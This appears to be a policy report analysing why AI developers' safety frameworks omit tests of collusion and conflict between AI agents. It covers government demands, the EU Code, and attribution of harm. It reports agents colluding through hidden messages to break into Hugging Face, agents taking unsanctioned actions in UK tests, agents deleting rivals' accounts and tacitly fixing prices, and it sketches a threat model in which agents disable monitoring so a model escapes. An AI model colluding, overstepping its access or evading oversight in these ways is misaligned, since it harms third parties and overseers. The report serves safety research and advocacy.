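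Anthropic has now made many of its plans public goals, and it grades its own progress toward them. One goal was to build, by January 2027, an internal system at least as good at finding ways around its filters as all the participants in its bug bounty program. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026.

GovAI initially worried that Anthropic would become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, but later took a more positive view. It thought being honest about constraints was better than keeping commitments the company would not follow. It still objected that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

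Version 3.4, from July 2026, appears to be the latest. Zinner checked Anthropic's policy page on November 12 and found no entry newer than the August Risk Report.

### Room for evidence about propensity

A company can support an argument with evidence that would make a poor threshold. If it doesn't have to reduce cooperation to one number, it can report that a model makes peace in one setting, fixes prices in another and doesn't resist exploitation in either, and explain what it thinks these results imply.

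Anthropic already accepts evidence of this kind in the row on misaligned AI, alongside monitoring, limits on what models can access, and tests of whether they could carry out sabotage unnoticed. But the row mentions only a propensity to mistreat "users", which might not cover everyone an uncooperative agent harms. An agent that wrecks a rival agent's work also harms the person the rival works for, who may be a customer of a different company or may not be using a Claude model at all.

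Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains such an argument about misalignment. It has eight main claims, several of them with supporting claims. Two of the main claims are that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that the company's threat modeling is sufficient. Anthropic also relies on its alignment assessment, which tests a model's behavior, to argue that its models are unlikely to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has found.

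Evidence about groups of agents could weaken several of these claims. Anderson finds the report generally thoughtful but thinks it underestimates the risk that many agents will fail in the same way at once. Agents that work in the same codebase could all react badly to one feature of it, or pick up bad behavior from one another. A safeguard designed to stop one misbehaving agent might then have to stop hundreds. A test of how readily agents join in one another's misconduct would be directly relevant to Anthropic's argument, even if the test had no passing score.

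Anthropic could also assess conflict between agents in its next Risk Report without changing its policy. The reports must cover the threats in the table, but the company may add others.

Even so, if a conflict evaluation went badly, Anthropic would have to explain why the remaining risk was acceptable, but the policy would not require it to restrict its agents. That would be degree 4 on the scale of adoption, or a weak form of degree 5. In the row on misalignment, Anthropic plans to describe its models' abilities, propensities and monitoring, along with the overall risk. It expects to be able to make the strong argument but doesn't guarantee that it will. This flexibility allows Anthropic to consider evidence about propensity, but also makes that evidence easier to explain away.

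Tests of propensity have a more definite role in the row on automated research, but as part of the response. The threshold itself is the ability to speed up research. Once a model meets it, Anthropic plans to systematically assess Claude's "behavioral patterns and propensities". It also plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for concerning behavior by people or AI systems.

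A cooperation evaluation could enter a framework in the same way, without a threshold of its own. The company would run it because its agents could now do important work together, without first having to prove that a particular score was dangerous. Anthropic has already determined that it meets the automated research threshold, although Zinner notes that it was still evaluating the implications in November. Its published plan for that threshold doesn't mention how Claude agents treat one another, even though a company that automates its research will probably have many agents working in the same codebase.

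## Government demand as an explanation

Since 2023, governments have asked AI companies about biological weapons and cyberattacks far more often than about how AI agents treat one another. If those requests determine what goes into a safety framework, companies should have added most tests after a government asked for them, and frameworks should cover few risks that no government asked about.

### What governments named

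President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). It covered models that could pose serious risks, for example by helping non-experts make or use weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception. Developers had to report safety test results to the government. Until official testing guidance existed, they had to include any results they already had on biological weapons, software exploits, self-replication, and the use of software to influence real or virtual events.

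The order's interim reporting rule applied to most models only if training took more than 10^26 computing operations, but the threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The reporting rules did not require developers to report how models behave toward one another.

Two days later, the UK opened an international summit at Bletchley Park. According to a UK government press release, the countries there agreed that misuse or problems of control could pose substantial risks, and were particularly concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. In its account to Parliament, the government also mentioned possible leaps in capability.

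The table lists these requests and the main ones that followed.

| Date | Request | Risks it names | Does it name interaction between agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | US executive order | Weapons, cyberattacks, evading control, self-replication | Not in its reporting rules |
| November 2023 | Bletchley summit | Misuse, loss of control, disinformation | No |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Severe risks, which companies specify themselves | No |
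| July 2025 | EU Code of Practice | Weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation | Yes, as a possible source of risk |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | Weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes without oversight, evading control | No |
| December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act | Weapons, serious crimes by unsupervised models | No |
| June 2026 | US executive order | Mainly cyberattacks | Unknown |
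| September 2026 | White House accord | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, misalignment | Not in press accounts |

According to METR, sixteen companies promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. Under the commitments, companies had to set thresholds for severe risks but could choose which risks to cover. A company could therefore have included a threshold for conflict between agents, but none of the twelve that had published frameworks by December 2025 did so.

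California's SB 53 is narrower. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if it is a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property losses, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

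An agent that attacked a rival's servers might meet the last condition, but only if the incident were enormous. A cartel of sellers' agents would probably fall outside the law however much it cost buyers, because price fixing is not one of the listed crimes. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, had a similar definition with a minimum of 100 victims, and lawmakers later agreed to bring it closer to California's.

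*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that California's choices in carrying out SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere. If so, other governments may copy the law's omissions as well as its provisions.

The most recent American request is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leaders of six companies signed on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The internal controls should monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways.

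That last requirement could cover some conflict between agents. In Anthropic's backend experiment, agents deleted their rivals' accounts, which their users would presumably call unintended. But the companies were thinking of models that get out of their test environments. Mascellino links the wording to recent cases of this involving models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models entering other organizations' systems without permission.

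The accord is also voluntary. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no means of enforcing it. In December the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, refers to the alignment of models "around critical areas", so the companies have some room to decide what to monitor.

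### Why these tests suited security agencies

Governments had agencies that could use tests of weapons and cyber capabilities. The 2023 order gave the US Energy Department 270 days to plan tools for testing whether a model's answers could pose nuclear, biological, chemical or infrastructure threats. The department runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, and its scientists can recognize a dangerous answer partly because they know things most companies are legally forbidden to know. The government also had a legal basis for demanding results, since the order relied on the Defense Production Act, a national defense law.

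The newer government institutes began with much the same subjects. The UK's AI Safety Institute, founded around the time of the Bletchley summit, published its first results in May 2024, covering chemistry and biology, cyberattacks, how well models work as agents, and how easily users can get around safeguards. When the US Commerce Department reorganized its own institute in June 2025, it told staff to focus on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

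Security agencies gained a larger role in June 2026, when President Trump signed an order on advanced AI. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, according to A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*. Rocco's *New Executive Order Strengthens AI Oversight and Cybersecurity as Technology Advances* describes a classified benchmarking process and links the order to worries about Anthropic's Mythos model.

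Brianna Rosen, a research director at the think tank IAPS, called the order's focus on cyber understandable but wanted the government to consider weapons and automated AI research too, which are also dangerous capabilities. Outsiders cannot tell whether the government has gone further, because it has kept the framework for these reviews confidential. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president in September to publish it.

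No single government body is obviously responsible for conflict between AI agents. Competition authorities would handle a cartel of sellers' agents, while an outage on shared servers would fall to whichever agency protects that infrastructure. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with harmful uses of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. Duball notes that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which shares responsibility for competition law with the Justice Department. Australia has a report on multi-agent systems, which is much weaker than a demand for test results.

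Military escalation is harder for this explanation to account for. Defense ministries have war-gaming staff, the relevant secrets and a clear duty to prevent accidental wars, yet they do not appear to have asked AI companies for escalation thresholds. They may test models for escalation in secret. They may also see this as a procurement problem, since a ministry that distrusts a model's advice can decline to use the model without asking the developer to restrict it for everyone else.

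Secrecy can also hinder a company's own tests. Nuclear weapons are the subject on which the government knows most and companies may know least, and OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear risks in 2025 partly for that reason. Although the EU Code names nuclear risks, the top two weapons tiers in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describe chemical and biological threats but not nuclear ones. In this case, a government's expertise and interest were not enough to produce a company threshold.

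### The two lists in the EU Code

Of the governments in the table, the European Union has come closest to asking about conflict between agents. Its AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and companies can sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to help show that they comply. The code's safety rules (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) include collusion and conflict in one list but omit them from another that matters more.

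The first list, in Appendix 1.3.2, gives ten propensities that could be sources of systemic risk. The ninth is "colluding" with other AI systems, and the tenth is "mis-coordination or conflict" with them. Together these cover the three kinds of failure that Hammond and colleagues had described five months earlier. A separate list of risk sources includes interactions with other AI systems in general.

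The second list, in Appendix 1.4, contains the four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.

A company has to do different things about the two lists.

| Step | Collusion and conflict | The four specified risks |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the risk | Consider them as possible causes when deciding which risks are systemic | Always treat the risk as systemic |
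| Scenarios, tests and estimates of harm | Required only if the company identifies a systemic risk | Required |
| Deciding what is acceptable | Tiers, or other criteria if tiers do not suit the risk | Measurable tiers based on capabilities |
| If the risk is unacceptable | The same duties, once the company has identified a systemic risk | Restrict or withhold the model as necessary, add protections and assess again |

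For example, a company might list the failure of a major cloud service as a risk its model could pose. It would then have to consider what could cause the failure, and the Code lists conflict with other agents as a possible cause. If the company decided the risk was systemic, it would have to write scenarios, run state-of-the-art tests, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and withhold the model if the risk was unacceptable. A conflict evaluation could reach degree 5 on the scale of adoption this way.

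If the company decided that the risk was not systemic, it would not have to test for conflict. It would only have to send a report describing how it identified risks to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models. Outsiders might not learn that the company had considered the question.

The definition of a systemic risk makes the second outcome more likely. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread widely. Conflict between agents could spread widely, and under the Code, speed and chain reactions are reasons to treat a risk as systemic. But Cobben and colleagues found that models' scores in dangerous games did not clearly rise or fall with general ability. A company could argue that the risk is not specific to advanced models because weaker ones also get into conflicts. The best reply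 is that conflicts between advanced models do more damage because these models are better at finding and disabling their rivals.

The rules on tiers also favor dangerous-capability evaluations. Samwald and colleagues require companies to define tiers by what a model can do, and allow but do not require them to add what it tends to do. Conflict evaluations mainly measure what a model tends to do, and would fit better under the "other criteria" that the Code permits for risks outside the four.

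Collusion fits more easily under loss of control, which the Code defines as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. An agent is harder to shut down if the model monitoring it covers up what it does, so a company could reasonably test for that kind of collusion as part of a risk it must assess anyway. This reasoning would not extend to price fixing or conflicts between customers' agents.

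The Code's examples of safety measures include techniques for "safe ecosystems of AI agents", such as ways to identify models, special communication protocols and tools for monitoring incidents. Companies may choose other measures instead.

### What happened to manipulation

Manipulation is a good test of this explanation because OpenAI stopped tracking it and then faced a legal demand to assess it.

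OpenAI tracked persuasion in its first framework, published in December 2023, weeks after governments raised concerns about disinformation at the Bletchley summit. It removed the category in April 2025, explaining in its new Preparedness Framework that persuasion did not fit its criteria for severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. OpenAI said it would continue to prohibit political manipulation and look for influence operations among its users. Three months later, the EU Code made harmful manipulation one of the four risks that signatories must assess.

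Persuasion returned as a risk in May 2026 in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which covers legal compliance. OpenAI says it may define catastrophic risk differently there than in its Preparedness Framework. It therefore most likely included persuasion because of the law, not because it had changed its mind about the risk.

OpenAI's reasoning in the two documents is similar. In 2026 it still thinks that monitoring after release and other measures outside the model often work better against manipulation than testing the model beforehand. It calls its approach exploratory because the field is young. It describes three risk tiers for each of weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. For manipulation it mentions a risk tier but does not describe any, and says it is at an early stage of working out how to assess the risk.

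OpenAI's treatment of manipulation appears to fall short of the EU Code, which requires companies to define measurable tiers for several risks, including manipulation. But OpenAI describes its document as a public summary, and the full framework that signatories must give the AI Office may contain more. On the public evidence, legal demand moved manipulation to degree 4, where the company names the risk, but not to degree 5, where a result triggers a safeguard.

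The pattern is similar for loss of control. OpenAI calls its tiers for this risk exploratory, except those for AI self-improvement, which it already tracked. So the firmest parts of the legal document cover risks that OpenAI had chosen to track on its own.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, two months after the Code appeared. It described the change as building on its research, so the Code may not have been the cause. Either way, the change shows that a company can set a threshold for manipulation if it wants to.

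OpenAI has a point about monitoring, because an influence campaign depends on fake accounts, audiences and coordination, much of which becomes visible only after release. But monitoring may detect a campaign after it has started to do harm, and researchers can test before release how well a model persuades volunteers. A developer could make the same argument for monitoring conflict between agents. If the EU added conflict to its list of four risks, developers might at first respond by describing their monitoring instead of adding an evaluation.

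### Influence in the other direction

Another problem with this explanation is that companies often acted before governments asked them to. Anthropic published its framework six weeks before Biden's order, and ARC had tested GPT-4 for self-replication months before that. When Biden asked companies in the order for their existing results on self-replication, at least one had already commissioned such a test.

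In July 2023, two months before Anthropic published its policy, seven companies made voluntary commitments at the White House. They agreed to test for biological and cyber risks and for self-replication, and their list also mentioned the effects of systems interacting and using tools. That last item could have led to cooperation evaluations, but it was vague, and the 2023 executive order's reporting rules did not repeat it. Officials and companies worked out the list together, so it is hard to say who was responsible for any one item.

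Later government requests followed company practice more closely. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both had frameworks before the Seoul summit asked companies to write them. California then required large developers to publish such documents. In its document for California and the EU, OpenAI credits METR's 2023 proposal for responsible scaling policies as an influence. The White House accord also followed company practice. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that the signatories had already adopted several of the accord's practices, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls the accord formalized industry self-regulation.

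Governments may not have asked for cooperation evaluations because companies had not shown them any, so the absence of government demand is weaker evidence than it first appears. Legislators who copy the existing frameworks will also leave out cooperation evaluations.

Laws can make gaps in safety frameworks harder to fill. Under SB 53, a large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for failing to follow its own framework. This makes promises about weapons and cyberattacks more credible, but it also gives a cautious company a reason not to add a risk it does not yet know how to measure, because a voluntary experiment would become a legal duty.

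Automated AI research is the clearest evidence that companies will add a risk to their safety frameworks without governments asking them to. The EU Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of risk, as it does collusion, although its definition of loss of control also mentions AI systems that improve themselves. California's definition of catastrophic risk does not name automated research. Yet six of the twelve companies METR compared had included it, and Google DeepMind did so more than a year before the Code. Companies see automated research happening in their own offices and have their own reasons to worry about it. They could have chosen to include conflict between agents too.

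Government demand therefore explains why companies keep weapons and cyber tests better than it explains why they started them. A company would now have to explain to the AI Office and to California why it was dropping its biology tests, but not why it was dropping a test of whether its agents form cartels.

### Governments start to test propensities

Government interest in AI models extends beyond what they can do. The UK institute, now called the AI Security Institute, published a case study on alignment testing in 2026. The institute tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in a simulated AI company. It found no confirmed sabotage, although two Claude models often refused to help with some of the research.

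This was a test of propensity. The institute also tried to keep models from recognizing the test by building a simulation that they could not reliably tell apart from records of real use.

The institute based its method on Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic had released publicly, so this is another case of a government adopting something a company had made. To turn the simulation into a conflict evaluation, the institute would need to add a second agent that works in the same codebase for somebody else, with instructions that conflict with the first agent's. It would also need a reason to run the evaluation. Governments have named loss of control, which includes sabotage of safety research, as a danger since Bletchley, but they have not yet asked the institute to prevent anything that would include a conflict between two customers' agents.

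## Attribution of harm when several agents are involved

When two customers' agents wreck each other's work, each customer can blame the other's agent, and each developer can blame the other's model. This suggests the last of the four explanations, that each developer can leave testing for such harm to somebody else, so nobody does it. A developer has good reason to adopt a test if a bad result would be its own fault and it could fix the problem by itself. Harm between agents may meet neither condition, because it also depends on other companies' models, what the users asked for, and the setting in which the agents met.

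Asking who is at fault can mean asking what caused the harm, who is legally liable for it, or who could have prevented it. The answers can differ, and a developer deciding whether a test is worth running should care most about who could have prevented the harm.

### Two pricing agents

Suppose two shops buy the same phone charger for $10 and sell it in an online marketplace. A hundred customers a day buy from whichever shop is cheaper, and they split evenly if the prices are equal. Each shop uses an agent from a different developer and tells it to maximize profit. The agents never exchange messages, but both start at the list price of $15, check each other's public price every few minutes, and match it.

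At $15, each shop sells 50 chargers a day and makes a $250 profit. If one agent cut its price to $13, the other would match it within minutes, and each shop would still sell about 50 chargers but make only about $150. Neither agent gains by cutting its price, so buyers pay $500 a day more in total than they would if competition pushed the price down to cost.

The example is simplified but plausible. Major retailers already use systems that change prices many times a day in response to competitors, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that an Australian research institute prepared for the Australian government. Anthropic's simulated sellers also matched prices without exchanging messages.

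An investigator could test for cause by replacing one agent at a time. If either shop switched to an agent that always charged $11, the other agent would lower its price to match. The high price therefore depends on both agents, as well as on the marketplace's public prices and the shops' instruction to maximize profit. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation, in which the harm comes from many individually reasonable actions and no single step is decisive. They distinguish it from cases in which the logs are incomplete, or complete but hard to interpret. Better records help in those cases, but with diffuse causation an investigator can only attribute the harm to all the agents together.

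Competition law in the United States and the European Union mainly targets agreements between competitors. A shop that watches a rival's price and matches it usually breaks no law, even if buyers pay more. Courts may eventually treat some behavior by agents as an agreement, but until they do, there could be nobody liable for this harm even when its causes are clear. If anyone were liable, it would more likely be the shops than the developers, because the shops chose and instructed the agents.

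Stricter liability rules alone would not settle who is responsible for the harm. Center for AI Safety's *AISN 79 OpenAI agents covert cooperation* mentions an Economist article that asked whether AI developers should be "treated like the owners of dangerous animals", who often have to pay for damage even if they were careful. But in the pricing case, the shop is more like the animal's owner and the developer is more like its breeder.

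**Prevention.** Several parties could have kept the price down, and each has a reason not to.

| Party | What it could do | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Either shop | Tell its agent to undercut the other shop | It would earn less |
| The marketplace | Slow down price changes, or hide live prices from agents | It may earn more commission when prices are high |
| Either developer | Train its model to cut prices that are far above cost | Its customers would earn less and might switch to another model |
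| A competition authority | Investigate prices that stay high | It may find no agreement to punish |

Either developer could end the high price alone, because keeping it up takes two agents. If one agent charged $11 and the other matched it, each shop would earn $50 a day instead of $250. The fix would cost the developer's own customer $200 a day, and most of the benefit would go to people who are not its customers. The developer would have this commercial reason not to act even if everyone agreed on who had caused the harm. A developer that refuses to help build biological weapons, by contrast, loses very little business.

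### Testing one agent at a time

The pricing agents charge the high price only when they compete with each other, so an evaluator who tested either one alone would probably pass it. Against a scripted rival that charged $11, the agent would also charge $11 and appear competitive.

In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for group effects of this kind in 15 simulated scenarios. They kept the agents' roles, prompts and goals fixed and changed only the conditions of their interaction, such as who could communicate with whom or how much it cost to jump a queue. They repeated each condition several times and defined failure in advance. Any change in the outcome was therefore probably due to the interaction.

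Sellers in the simulations drifted toward high prices even though they had no explicit way to coordinate. When agents competed for cheap computing time, two of them sometimes favored each other and delayed the rest. Agents making group decisions gave in to the majority even when the moderator initially opposed it. They also dropped plans that met the required standards once an agent with apparent authority preferred something else.

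Agents told to avoid collusion or behave fairly often still settled into exploitative strategies when these were advantageous and nothing in the environment enforced the rule. Huang and colleagues conclude that safeguards on individual agents alone cannot prevent such risks. This partly supports the attribution argument, because it means that some of the best remedies have to come from whoever designs the market.

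But the same study weakens the claim that no single developer can run the test, because one research team simulated every participant without needing rival companies to cooperate. A developer could do the same with copies of its own model and competitors' public models. Andon Labs already runs models from competing developers in one market.

Group tests are harder to interpret, though. Reid and colleagues point out that the number of possible situations grows very quickly as agents are added, and that identical starting points can lead to different outcomes, so evaluators need to repeat the tests many times. Agents also adapt to one another, and the connections between them change after deployment. If agents form a cartel in a simulation, that is therefore a good reason to look for cartels in real markets, but the simulation is a poor guide to how common they are.

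### One organization or several

Reid and colleagues base their analysis on how much governance the interacting agents share. If one organization runs all the agents, it sets their goals and permissions, can keep a complete record, and can stop any of them. Responsibility can still be unclear, for instance when several agents share one account. The remedy is to give each agent its own identity and a named owner. The organization can also decide in advance who will answer for failures, so that accountability doesn't depend on finding which agent went wrong.

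When several organizations run the agents, each organization's logs cover only its own systems. It cannot inspect the other agents' design or reverse a binding deal by itself. Reid and colleagues therefore describe shared agreements that settle who is liable and how to resolve disputes, along with shared infrastructure such as systems for identifying agents. On the open internet, agents may interact without any such agreement.

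An agreement could clarify who should test the pricing agents. For example, the marketplace could require group tests before admitting an agent. An agreement on liability would do less for the buyers, who overpaid but were not parties to it.

Responsibility can be manageable even when several organizations are involved. A flight from Sydney to Singapore involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, and it is routine because everyone follows rules set through an international body. Agents from different companies have no rules as well established, and a company may not notice that it needs them. For example, if a company builds a service agent for human customers and a customer sends an agent instead, the company's agent is now interacting with one from another organization.

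Separate organizations can also use the same model. Reid and colleagues expect this to be common, because companies buy from the same few providers and usually cannot see what the other side has bought. The two shops might buy pricing agents from different vendors that both rely on one developer's model. The high price would then not depend on any other developer's model, and that one developer could change both agents at once.

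Most of this is still a future problem. The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 rarely connected agents to one another deliberately. Incidents in which one organization ran every agent provide better evidence of how developers respond.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI meant to keep agents separate in the cyber evaluations that led to the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, but the agents found ways to leave messages for one another, share discoveries and divide up work. About 1,200 agents took part in this exchange, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*.

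OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused after reasoning that it should not do unauthorized harm to real systems. Another agent then posted a message telling it to go ahead, and the first agent treated this as permission. A test of the first agent alone might have recorded a refusal. Other agents saw what the group was doing and declined to join in.

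Responsibility was unusually clear because OpenAI had trained the models, chosen the tasks and built the environment. It publicly acknowledged its role on July 21, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI believes the unauthorized communication grew out of how it trained agents to work in teams. It also admits that one of its teams had noticed agents exchanging messages in late May, and that such signs should have led to an earlier response.

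OpenAI's testing did change. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra, which came out six weeks after that acknowledgment, includes new measurements of unintended communication between agents:

| What OpenAI measured | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Speculated about other agents and possible contact during a hard cyber task | 43% | Under 4% |
| Engaged with a message board it had not been asked to use | 84% | 27% |
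| Followed improper instructions on the board | 52% | 0% |

In the message board test, an agent doing an ordinary browsing task came across messages urging it, for example, to disclose private information or approve illicit access. OpenAI repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behavior, so the percentages don't measure how often such behavior would occur in normal use.

These are narrow tests of collusion. The messages on the board were written in advance, so no second agent could bargain, retaliate or change its mind. OpenAI also notes that it had seen agents communicate with one another while working for the same user in the same coding tool, and that none of its measurements cover this. The card's section on these tests sets no rate at which OpenAI would have to withhold a model, so the tests are at degree 3 on the scale of adoption.

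The company is also building training environments that teach models to distrust unauthorized instructions from other agents. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires automated monitoring of the model's reasoning in all training and evaluation that involves tools. After the most severe alerts, the company expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

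The sequence fits the attribution explanation, because OpenAI was clearly responsible and soon had tests. But OpenAI was just as responsible in May, when one of its teams first saw the messages, and these tests came only after the break-in. Public embarrassment, or the link to a cyber risk that OpenAI already tracked, could explain the new tests equally well. Anthropic's backend experiment also suggests that clear responsibility is not enough by itself, since Anthropic ran every agent in it but has not added a threshold for sabotage between agents.

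### The UK tests

In the OpenAI case, the developer and the operator were the same company. They were separate organizations when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models in 122 runs of cybersecurity exercises. AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the agents' full ability.

In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations, according to ITPro's *Anthropic's Mythos AI tried to dupe devs in social engineering attack*. One agent publicly offered to cooperate with others on the same challenge and explained how to reuse what it had left behind. Agents in later runs found and used this material. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

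AISI, as the operator, chose the conditions. But the models mattered too, since Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorized actions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, and the other five models took none. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* quotes Anthropic describing the conditions as unrepresentative of its production models and OpenAI saying that they did not reflect ordinary use.

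The developers had a point about the test setting. When OpenAI later tested how often a model would compromise infrastructure in a cyber evaluation, it found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. But a developer that attributes a bad result to the test setting still has to show that its customers' settings are safer, and customers can also give agents broad access and weak supervision.

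AISI committed to continuous monitoring, tighter network controls and an independent review with METR, according to Information Security Buzz. These measures mainly contain agents and do not test how they cooperate. On September 28, AISI also published a new evaluation in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations. In OpenAI's own test after the Hugging Face incident, Astra had never attacked the surrounding systems. The tests differ, so the results don't contradict each other, but they show why a developer's clean result may not be enough.

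Shared blame doesn't always stop a developer from acting. Anthropic said Claude models had entered other organizations' systems because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside company that helped run its evaluations, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. The models had been told they were in a simulation but had live internet access. Anthropic still tightened its security rules and adjusted its training, ITPro reported.

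### Misuse involves a third party too

The attribution argument also fits poorly with the risks that companies already test for. Developers test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, even though that person would be a third party whom they neither chose nor control. The attacker intends the harm and would bear most of the legal blame, and other people may have supplied the equipment.

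A defender of the argument could reply that withholding the model's help may stop an attack if the model supplies a skill the attacker lacks. In the pricing case, the developer's contribution is easier to replace, because a shop could match its rival's price with a simple program that uses no language model.

This reply works for price matching but not for most of the other behavior described here. No simple program could have improvised the sabotage in Anthropic's backend experiment or organized the work of OpenAI's agents. The models supplied the skill in both, as they do in the misuse cases that companies test for.

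Another possible reply is that a developer can detect misuse from one side of the interaction, but the same is true of many kinds of conflict between agents. A filter can block a request for help with a pathogen without any other information about the attacker. Similarly, a developer can see its own agent delete a stranger's account or obey a stranger's instructions without another company's logs. The reply does apply to a cartel that never communicates, because recognizing one requires comparing both sellers' prices with their costs.

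The severity of the harm may explain more than either reply. A developer has good reason to prevent an attack that would kill thousands of people, even if its own contribution would be small, and is under less pressure to prevent overpriced chargers, whoever is to blame.

Misuse evaluations also show how to test a model when someone else is partly at fault. The evaluator assumes there is an attacker and measures how much the model helps. Evaluators can likewise assume a hostile or careless partner and measure how the developer's own agent responds, as OpenAI's message board test does. This method misses harm that arises when every agent behaves reasonably, as in the pricing case. Finding that kind of harm requires testing the agents together, and the developer may learn that the best fix is a marketplace rule it has no power to make.

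## What advocates of conflict evaluations could do differently

Researchers at universities, charities and some AI companies want more testing of how agents behave in conflicts. They can choose which harm to describe, what kind of test to build and whom to ask for it, though they cannot rewrite competition law or make rival companies share logs. The history of weapons and cyber tests suggests five things they could try.

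### Describe one severe harm step by step

Weapons tests rest on threat models from specialists, and conflict evaluations still lack one that ends in a catastrophe. The most promising subject is probably sabotage between agents inside an AI company:

1. A developer runs hundreds of agents in one codebase. Some do research, and others maintain the systems that monitor models.
2. One manager tells the research agents to free up computing power. Another tells the monitoring agents to log every training run, which uses a lot of it.
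3. The research agents treat the logging as obstruction, shut it down and disguise their own processes. They are copies of one model, so many of them do this at once.
4. While the logging is off, a model with dangerous hacking skills breaks out of its test environment, or a thief copies its weights.

Companies already treat the last step as a severe risk. The third step resembles what happened in Anthropic's backend experiment, where much less was at stake. One developer runs all the agents, so that developer is clearly responsible.

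Recent incidents support this threat model less than they seem to. Anderson discusses the Hugging Face break-in, the UK institute's tests, and a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. In that campaign, a hacking group had Claude split the work into harmless-looking pieces for other Claude agents to carry out. In all three cases the agents worked together when they should not have, which is a good argument for testing collusion but not evidence of conflict.

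A narrow threat model leaves out cartels, wars and fights between customers' agents, and some advocates care more about those problems. Writing one would also require help from security engineers who know how companies monitor their agents, and much of that information is private. The attempt fails if those engineers find a step in the threat model that wouldn't work, for example because the logging runs on machines that research agents cannot reach.

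### Use a category that companies already have

Sabotage by a single model entered Anthropic's policy quickly. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it found it hard to rule out that the model had reached its threshold for automated research, so it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on February 10, 2026. Two weeks later it rewrote its policy around regular Risk Reports, and sabotage was the first threat model for autonomous AI in its February Risk Report.

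Advocates could ask companies to assess sabotage between agents as part of the same risk, which Anthropic now calls misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. Existing tests may need only modest changes. Researchers writing on Anthropic's alignment blog placed models, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, in a fictional project at an AI company. They looked for covert sabotage, in which a model secretly changes the work instead of refusing or raising the problem. A conflict version would add a second agent with an incompatible assignment.

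An outside evaluator could also run the test at several companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of misalignment risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

Using an existing category would reduce the conflict test's influence, because the test would be one piece of evidence among many. A company might also argue that agents faithfully following incompatible instructions are not misaligned. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Advocates should ask the company beforehand what conflict result would change such a rating. If the company can't name one, the test will appear in the report without affecting the decision.

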